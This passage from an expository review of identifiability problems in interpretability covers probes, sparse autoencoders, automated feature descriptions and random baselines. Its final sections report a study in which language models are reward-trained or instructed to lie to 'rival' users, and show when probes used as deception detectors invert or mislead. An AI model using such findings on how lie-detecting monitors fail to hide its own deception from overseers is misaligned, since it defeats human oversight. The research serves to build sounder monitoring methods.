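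Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, standing for the sentiment and the topic of a text on some numerical scale. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

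Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normals.

Suppose a process g turns the true factors into a text, x = g(z₁, z₂). Under a rival theory, the true factors are w₁ and w₂, and the process first undoes the rotation and then applies g. Both theories predict the same texts with the same frequencies, but their factors differ. Raising the sentiment z₁ by 1 changes only one factor under the first theory, but under the second it changes both, raising w₁ by 0.71 and lowering w₂ by 0.71. A method that works from the texts alone returns the same answer whichever theory is true, so under at least one theory its answer must mix the true factors together.

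The full proof extends this to factors that are not normal. It replaces each factor's value with its percentile, replaces the percentile with the matching value of a standard normal, rotates, and then reverses the first two steps.

The rival theory depends on being free to choose any generating process. If the process must be linear and the factors are not normally distributed, a classical result from independent component analysis shows that the factors can be identified. For example, two factors spread evenly over a range fill a square. A linear process turns the square into a parallelogram, whose sides show where the original axes now point.

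*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example showing that normally distributed concepts may not be identifiable even when the activations are linear in them. If the activations are Gc, where G is a matrix and c is a list of independent standard normal concepts, their distribution depends only on the covariance GGᵀ. Rotating the concepts by a matrix R replaces G with GR, which leaves the distribution unchanged because (GR)(GR)ᵀ = GGᵀ.

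Squires and Ravikumar also allow the link between concepts and activations to be noisy, which creates a different way for two accounts to fit the same data. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. On one account, two equally common concepts produce them, with c always giving u and d always giving v. On another, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and concept b the rest; b always gives v, while a gives u two thirds of the time and v otherwise. The probability of v is then ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ = ½, the same as on the first account. Observing v settles which concept was present on the first account but leaves a and b equally likely on the second. Fodor's disjunction problem has the same form, since some occurrences of v are noisy instances of a on one account, while all of them are correct signals of d on the other.

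Their main theorem reduces identifiability to finding the overlap between two sets of ways to redescribe the concepts. The first set contains the redescriptions that respect the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed, and the second contains those that respect the assumptions about how concepts produce activations. In the linear example with normal concepts, rotations belong to both sets. Assuming that the concepts are not normal removes rotations from the first set.

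### How much the worst case matters in practice

Locatello's theorem proves that there is a rival representation that mixes the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this does not prove training would ever produce one, because real data has structure that the theorem does not account for, and some methods may naturally settle on the true factors.

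Locatello and colleagues looked for this problem by training more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods and seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Adding the strength of each method's main setting raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remainder. Some runs scored well, but no measure computed without labels reliably identified them. Choosing settings on one labelled dataset and reusing them on another did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials. These were small image models, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the results show that the problem can occur in ordinary training.

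The counting argument is similarly pessimistic because it treats all 64 rules equally, whereas training strongly favours some over others. Such a preference helps only if it matches the facts, which is why Locatello and colleagues conclude that assumptions are needed about the data as well as the method. Like Goodman's entrenchment and Lewis's naturalness, a bias towards simple rules disfavours invented predicates but doesn't help choose between two ordinary ones.

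### Labels, interventions and paired samples

Several kinds of extra information can undo the rotation. Given sentiment labels for some texts, a researcher can fit a linear function of w₁ and w₂ to them and recover the direction that corresponds to z₁. This fails if the labels always agree with those of another concept. If the researcher can instead intervene on sentiment alone, both w₁ and w₂ will change, which shows that they are mixtures.

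Pairs of texts can be used to identify concepts without labelling which concepts differ between them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the differences between the activations for two texts. In one pair, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", the descriptive adjective, colour and texture change, while the shape and object stay the same. The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels everything the texts share.

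The autoencoder represents each difference with as few changed concepts as possible. In the two-factor example, a pair that differs only in sentiment has the change (1, 0), and a pair that differs only in topic has (0, 1), so each change has one non-zero entry. After the rotation, these become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which have two non-zero entries each. A limit on the average number of changed concepts therefore rules out the rotation.

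If sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the true description and the rotated one both need two non-zero numbers per pair, so the limit on non-zero numbers no longer gives a reason to prefer the true one.

The proof rules out this situation by requiring that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed together include changes in all the others. Every pair could still change nine out of ten concepts, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs, and the concepts may be correlated. The proof also requires that different combinations of changes have different effects on the activations, and that the changes vary continuously and in enough directions. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the changing concepts up to permutation and scaling.

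Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2-2B, Google's small language model, using a score that equals 1 when the recovered components match the concept labels perfectly. On simple word pairs that varied one of two correlated concepts at a time, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a ready-made sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for probes trained with labels. On existing datasets its advantage over the autoencoder was often slight, such as 0.76 against 0.74 for truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 for refusal. The labelled probes scored higher on both, at 0.78 and 0.90. The guarantee helped most on data the researchers had built around known concepts.

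The trained system also differs from the one in the proof. The proof limits how many concepts change and gives the autoencoder exactly one component per concept. Training instead limits the total size of the changes, and the language-model experiments used as many components as the activations have dimensions. Researchers also cannot easily check the condition on the pairs, because it concerns concepts that nobody has labelled.

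Even directions that a theorem identifies perfectly would come without concept names. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest steering the model along each recovered direction and interpreting what changes in its text, so a person still chooses the name.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Evidence from one level is not enough by itself to answer questions at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

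At the first level, association, a researcher checks whether the activations h at some layer predict whether the model refuses (y), meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal can be decoded from the layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it.

At the second level, the researcher intervenes by replacing h with a chosen value h̃, leaving the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). A difference shows that changing this layer changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, because other pathways might have the same effect. The effect may also disappear on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals.

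The third level concerns counterfactuals about a single case. For a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, the researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a theory of how the parts of the computation depend on one another.

In medicine, nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, because the same patient can't both receive and not receive a treatment. With a language model, however, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider it an open question when such a rerun is a true counterfactual. The answer depends on what else should stay fixed.

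Moving up a level, such as from observation to intervention, does not guarantee an answer. An intervention that always changes sentiment and topic together cannot distinguish between them, just as a dataset in which they always vary together cannot. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues therefore hold that what is identifiable depends on the interactions a researcher has tried. They separate two problems: the evidence may come from too low a level, or it may come from the right level but still fit several hypotheses.

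They also argue that some uses require concepts to be identified more fully than others. A linear classifier works equally well on rotated activations, because its weights can undo the rotation. Steering may require only separating a group of related concepts from everything else, while editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires separating each concept from the others.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how the study assigned verbs such as "encodes" to levels. The study attributes the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

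### Queries, explanations and misfit

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a problem of statistical inference. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

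Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of queries about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The overall misfit of an explanation e is its average over the queries:

L(e) = E[ D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ

The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest misfit, counting explanations as the same when they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. On Luikham's instructed exchanges, "tracks deception" and "tracks the instruction" have equal misfit, so a task with those queries and those two explanations is not identifiable.

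This framework distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error covers results that change with the sample or random seed, and uncorrected multiple tests like those in the salmon study. Misspecification means that even the best explanation the method allows fits badly, as when a researcher allows only linear probes but the network stores the concept in some other form. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last failure is a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as reporting that a network computes a concept when the experiment showed only that a probe can decode it.

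Comparing a trained network with random ones catches some of these failures. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using BERT, an older language model, and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. The comparison does not help distinguish coextensive features, however, because their labels are identical whichever network the researcher probes.

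Non-identifiability has two sources in their account. Underspecification occurs when the data doesn't determine which of several explanations is right, and it mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination occurs when a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and it mainly affects methods that intervene.

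To address underspecification, Méloux and colleagues recommend restricting the admissible explanations, for instance by requiring simplicity. This works poorly for the lie detector. A researcher could make the task identifiable by excluding "tracks the instruction" from the candidate explanations, but the conclusion would then be an assumption, and Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report it as one. For overdetermination, they recommend richer queries and give a small example.

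A network has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit is a subset of the units that supposedly explains the network's behaviour. To test a circuit, the researcher sets all other units to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. The table shows the output of the network and of each possible circuit, first on ordinary inputs and then with one unit forced to 1.

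| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, unit 1 forced to 1 | X = 0, unit 2 forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unit 1 only** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Unit 2 only** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both units** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Neither unit** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out "both units", the only correct answer, and leaves a tie between the other two. Since the units play identical roles, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn rules out both wrong answers.

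Adding queries can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, as observing another case does in the counting argument. But a new query helps choose between explanations only if they predict different results for it. In this example, the researcher knew about both units and could force each one separately. Researchers who enumerated the possible explanations of small networks found many that fit but were incompatible with each other. Méloux and colleagues regard finding interventions that distinguish the competing explanations as an open problem in large networks, where a second pathway may operate only in some contexts.

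## Naming features from their scores on a dataset

Researchers often name features without intervening on the model. They train a probe to detect a chosen concept, infer a name from the inputs that activate a component most strongly, or have a language model write a description and score it on new text. With all three methods, a name can come from a meaningless pattern that a flexible method found by chance. The name can also be wrong because two features coincide in the data, and a safeguard against one error may not prevent the other.

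### Training a probe on labelled examples

The fitted weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, which image-model researchers call a concept activation vector. High accuracy on held-out inputs shows that the probed layer's activations contain something that predicts the label on inputs of this kind. That could be the concept, something that accompanies it, or a mixture of both.

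A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, published in 2019. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags follow no rule of the language, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

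selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hypothetical probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on random tags has a selectivity of 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. One with 95% and 65% has a selectivity of 30 points. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the language model ELMo were not selective.

Control tasks do not help with coinciding features, because a probe has the same selectivity for any two features with identical labels.

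A probe may rely on more than the concept even when the data contains separating cases. Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma proved in 2022 that a probe is likely to use other features even if the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. Suppose, for example, that a layer has one number for how strongly an image suggests a horse and another for how strongly it suggests pasture. The table compares a probe that uses only the horse signal with one that weights both signals equally.

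| Training image | Horse signal | Pasture signal | Distance from boundary, horse only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint horse on pasture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear horse, no pasture | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Possibly no horse, no pasture | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clearly no horse, pasture | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four images correctly. Many fitting procedures tend to find the boundary farthest from its nearest example, which here is the one with equal weights. The second and fourth images are separating cases, but they lie too far from that boundary to make the probe rely more on the horse signal. A faint horse on a beach, with signals of 1 and −1, would score exactly 0, so the equal-weight probe could not classify it.

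Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do with correlated features alone. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then searched other images without the object for 50 that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so the second "horse" probe had no horses among its positive examples.

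The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, half of which contained the object, and the false-positive probes averaged 74%. A probe can therefore reach 74% accuracy without being trained on any example of the concept. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

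The similarity is harder to interpret than the accuracy. The second probe learned from images that the first had scored highly, so their directions would be similar whatever the first probe had picked up. Some false positives may also share real parts with the object, as a cow does with a horse. The figure of 0.62 may overstate how far ordinary probes rely on surroundings.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of surroundings more directly by replacing the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes fell from 83% accuracy to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The oddness of an object pasted onto an unrelated scene could account for some of the drop, but it is unlikely to account for all of it, because probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59% on the same pictures. Maps of the image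 areas that raised the score also showed that probes for "building" often used the upper corners, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

One remedy is to choose negative examples that resemble the positives, such as pastures without horses. Unlike a control task, this addresses coinciding features, because such images show one feature without the other. How much they help depends on the method. A popular alternative to classifier probes, described by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. If a correlated feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate it. The remedy also requires such images to exist. If every pasture in the collection has a horse, a search for false positives cannot return a pasture without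 one.

### Reading a name off the strongest examples

A researcher who has no concept in mind can run a large dataset through the model, rank the inputs by how strongly they activate a component, and look for what the top ten have in common. A clear pattern shows what is typical of the component's strongest activations in that dataset, but it is little evidence about weaker ones. Any ten inputs that share one property also probably share others.

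Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined which sentences from four datasets most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top examples from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Judging from these examples, the neuron might have responded to song titles or to the form of the question. But in one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

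To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions in the activation space, but they agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

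The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but finding one didn't show that the neuron was special, since a random direction produced patterns just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the space, in which BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest cluster changes with the collection.

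Repeating the analysis on other datasets partly addresses this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. In each of four datasets, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost never in all four, so some directions have a consistent meaning. The extra datasets eliminated most of the candidates, including real patterns that held in only one dataset, but they could not have separated two features that coincide in all four.

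The names given to neurons in image models also depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network trained to recognise scenes. They used Network Dissection, which names neurons automatically, using images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. A label's score is the area where the neuron is strongly active and the label applies, divided by the area where either is true. The neuron gets the label with the highest score. The researchers labelled 123 neurons once with the ADE20k dataset and once with the Pascal dataset, and 60 of them received very different labels. The table gives some examples, with rounded scores in parentheses.

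| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 185 | chair (0.08) | horse (0.15) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider that these neurons might respond to several things, but doubt it because the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04, the method's usual threshold, on the other. But a neuron can respond to a concept that scores below the threshold. Suppose that horses fill only 2% of the area that activates a neuron in ADE20k. Even if the neuron responds to every part of every horse, "horse" scores 0.02. The neuron could therefore respond to both pool tables and horses, or to a shape they share, such as a broad body on legs.

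The paper groups neuron 435 with those whose labels are the same or similar, but its labels, runway and airplane, name different things that often appear in the same photograph. If the neuron responds to only one of them, at least one of the labels is wrong, and the scores can't be used to tell which. Labels from two datasets can seem to agree even when one is wrong, if the same objects appear together in both datasets.

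Concept activation vectors also changed with the collection. For 32 concepts, vectors trained on each collection detected the concept well in that collection, with average AUROCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. Accuracy on one collection therefore leaves the direction largely undetermined. The two vectors may still detect the same thing, because quite different directions in a high-dimensional space can separate the same examples.

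Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the model's training data, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several different datasets. A dataset that resembles the training data better shows how a component responds to the inputs the model was built for. But features that coincide in the training data also coincide in a similar dataset, so different datasets are more useful for separating them.

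### Having a language model write the description

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore give a language model some texts that strongly activate a feature, often with the active words marked, and ask it for a short description. They then test the description on other texts.

In a simulation test, a second language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Two other tests need less compute. In detection, the model only picks out the texts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it picks out the texts in which the activating words are correctly marked. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys these methods and reports that when GPT-4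 described all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on simulation. A low score may result from a poor description or a poor simulator.

A high score shows that the second model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on texts like those in the test. Any other description that leads to the same predictions would get the same score.

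Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether high scores show that a model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The random networks scored much like the trained ones in many settings, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control condition where each occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers as its input, so the network could not recognise repeated words.

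The control suggests that random networks score well because they receive the same numbers whenever the same word appears, and some of that information survives in their later layers. In one untrained model, a feature's three strongest examples all contained the word "trainers". One mentioned trainers at a tennis club, another came from a report on simulators, and the third came from an advertisement for Asics shoes. The Llama model's description began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". "The word 'trainers'" would have been a better description, and correct, even though the network had learned nothing.

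Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct words activated each feature. Features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the later layers of trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features still had accurate descriptions. The finding therefore shows that the average score does not distinguish a learned concept from a repeated word. Heap and colleagues point out that it does not show that autoencoders fail on trained models.

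A related baseline keeps the trained model but restricts the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B. In some autoencoders they fixed the feature directions at random values, or allowed them to move only a limited distance from random starting points. In others they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, leaving only the threshold to adjust. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test that uses single features as probes.

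These autoencoders were only partly random. In those with fixed directions, training could still adjust when each feature became active, which is what an interpretability score measures. Directions that could move had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. The autoencoders with fixed activation weights are a stricter test. They resemble the random directions in BERT that yielded patterns as often as neurons did.

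Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Autoencoders that learn very different features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the model uses a given feature.

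Random baselines can be more specific than a fully scrambled network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes variants such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained model, which help locate the source of a finding. It still calls such corrections a low bar. They can show that a score does not depend on training but, as with probes, they can't distinguish between names that fit the same cases.

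### Near misses, several concepts and effects on outputs

To separate rival descriptions, the test texts have to include cases on which they disagree. Suppose a feature is active on every text that contains the word "trainers" and on no others. A researcher tests three descriptions on 100 active texts, half about coaches and half about shoes, and 100 inactive ones. The inactive texts are either random or near misses that discuss coaches and sports shoes, in equal numbers, without using the word. If a language model applies each description perfectly, the accuracies are:

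| Description | Random inactive texts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "The word 'trainers'" | 100% | 100% |
| "Coaches or sports shoes" | 100% | 50% |
| "People who train others" | 75% | 50% |

With random texts, the top two descriptions score equally. Near misses separate them because they match the broader description but do not activate the feature. But near misses cannot show that a description is too narrow. If the feature also responded to "sneakers", the researcher would learn this only by including texts that activate the feature but don't contain "trainers". The strongest examples may well include no such texts.

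Another way to find descriptions that are too broad is to write new texts that fit the description and check whether they activate the feature. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) did this as part of a method that gives each feature several descriptions. They took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model describe each group. A language model then wrote ten texts for each description, and Kopf and colleagues calculated how often these activated the feature more strongly than 1,000 random texts did.

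For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the older method, which gives one description per neuron. However, picking the best of five after scoring gives the new method five chances to do well. The average over all five was 0.65, almost the same as the older method. For sparse autoencoder features in two other models, even the best descriptions averaged only 0.57 and 0.54, close to chance. One possible reason is that a sparse feature may be completely inactive on both the new and the random texts, and the published formula gives no credit for ties. Using random texts for comparison also makes this an easy test of which description is right, since a text about coaching differs from most random texts in many ways.

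Allowing several descriptions per feature can correct a name that was too simple. Earlier work had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but Kopf and colleagues' method found groups as different as quantities and indefinite articles. However, the method always makes five groups, and a list of five concepts can describe almost any set of texts. The neuron might respond to several unrelated things or to one broader property, such as words that indicate how many of something there are. Both explanations could fit the same activations, and allowing lists increases the number of explanations that fit.

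Other methods also consider a feature's effect on the model's output. Feldhus and Kopf cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) among the studies that test descriptions by intervening on the feature or steering with it. Such tests can separate descriptions that match the same inputs. For example, two features might both be active on questions about songs, while one makes the model more likely to write song titles and the other makes it more likely to write a question mark. In Kopf and colleagues' comparison, output-based descriptions scored 0.58 on Gemma's autoencoder features, slightly above the 0.54 for the best of PRISM's five descriptions, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The scores were based only on which texts activated a feature, so they did not test whether the descriptions predicted its effects. A feature may also respond to one thing and promote another, in which case it needs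 two descriptions, however accurate each one is.

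## Experiments in which the overlap between concepts is controlled

In most of the studies described so far, researchers took their data as they found it, so they could not be sure what a probe or feature tracked. An experimenter who builds the dataset can set how often two concepts occur together and label both in every example. The labels then show when a probe tracks the wrong concept, and changing only the overlap shows whether the overlap caused the error. Because such experiments are artificial, they can show that a method fails under known conditions but not how often those conditions arise.

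### A game with a secret bit

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for that value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the other one. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial. For example, if the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

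Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. They gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and lost points for a false answer to an ally or a true answer to a rival. Other models were only instructed to deceive rivals. Jayabahu then trained probes to predict the flag from the activations just before the answer.

Each trial has a true value and a prescribed answer, the value the rules require the model to report. On ally trials the two are always the same, so training on either label gives the same probe. This is the perfect aliasing described earlier. On rival trials they are always opposites, so every rival trial is a separating case.

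This fixes the relation between the probe's two scores on rival trials. Let s₁ be the probe's output on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and s₀ its output on one where the flag is 0. AUROC counts a tie as half, so for the truth it is

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases change places:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

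Either one output is higher or the two tie, so these probabilities cover every possibility and the two AUROCs add up to 1. Suppose the probe outputs 0.2 and 0.6 on two rival trials where the flag is 1, and 0.9 and 0.4 on two where it is 0. Only one of the four pairs, 0.6 and 0.4, is in the right order for the truth, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC is 0.75.

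A probe that scores close to 0 as a truth detector therefore detects the prescribed answer very well. Without the second label, a researcher might take the low score as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

### Adding rival trials to the training data

Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on ally and rival trials together, testing both on the same held-out rival trials. The main result comes from Google's Gemma-2-9B, which lied to rivals every time after reinforcement learning. At the model's final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. The mixed-trained probe scored 1.000 in all three, so the truth could still be decoded. The table shows this result and some of the others.

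| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Mixed-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

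In four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the directions of the mixed-trained and ally-trained probes was between 0.53 and 0.59. It would be −1 if the mixed-trained probe were just the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The mixed-trained probe also cannot be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of role and prescribed answer follows that pattern. The activations must therefore contain something beyond the role and the prescribed answer.

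The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the flag, so about half of their answers were false. Their ally-trained probes mostly ranked rival trials by the truth. Training on identical labels from ally trials thus produced probes that followed the truth in some models and the prescribed answer in others. Jayabahu tried to use how often a model lied and how confident its answers were to predict which one the probe would follow, but neither worked across models. The result also depends on the layer. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-trained probe detected the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones.

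### Two perfect probes that disagree

In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a probe on ally trials with one of them, the reference wording. For each of the other 14 wordings, Jayabahu compared this probe with a new one, also trained on ally trials. On rival trials, the new probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the reused probe never fell below 0.875.

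For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe scored 0.986. Ordinary validation used only ally trials, so it could not have shown which probe to trust. A researcher who trained a new probe for each wording might have concluded that this wording reversed the model's representation of truth, when much of the change came from the probe.

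Reusing a probe is sometimes worse than training a new one. Jayabahu also tested a version, described below, in which the model has to work out the flag. Probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on one model, while new probes reached 1.000.

Models that differ in how they were trained can also differ in how reliably they deceive. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reinforcement learning but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to deceive. The instructed model was also less reliable, lying to rivals only 74% of the time, so the gap in scores was not enough to show that reward training hides the truth in a way that instructions do not. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs from other model families in which both models always played correctly, and both members of every pair scored 0.000.

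### Limits of the secret-bit results

The study has one author and uses a single game with one-letter answers. The mixed-trained probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-trained ones had about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The results therefore show that the truth can be decoded, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

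A larger problem is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the mixed-trained probe may only be detecting a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with prompts in which the model had to work out the flag, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule about which should be longer. On an instructed Gemma model, a mixed-trained probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas probes could decode a stated flag by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not detecting a word copied from the prompt. But the instructed models often played this version wrongly, and all three attempts to teach it with reinforcement learning failed. Nobody has yet reproduced the main result with a truth that the model must infer.

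Steering with the better probe's direction also had little effect on behaviour. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. On rival trials where the flag was 1, Jayabahu found that steering an instructed model with the mixed-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The model may not use the information that the better probe detects. The larger effect of the ally-trained direction doesn't show that it represents truth, because adding the same direction on every trial could just make the model more likely to answer "1".

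### Truth and negation

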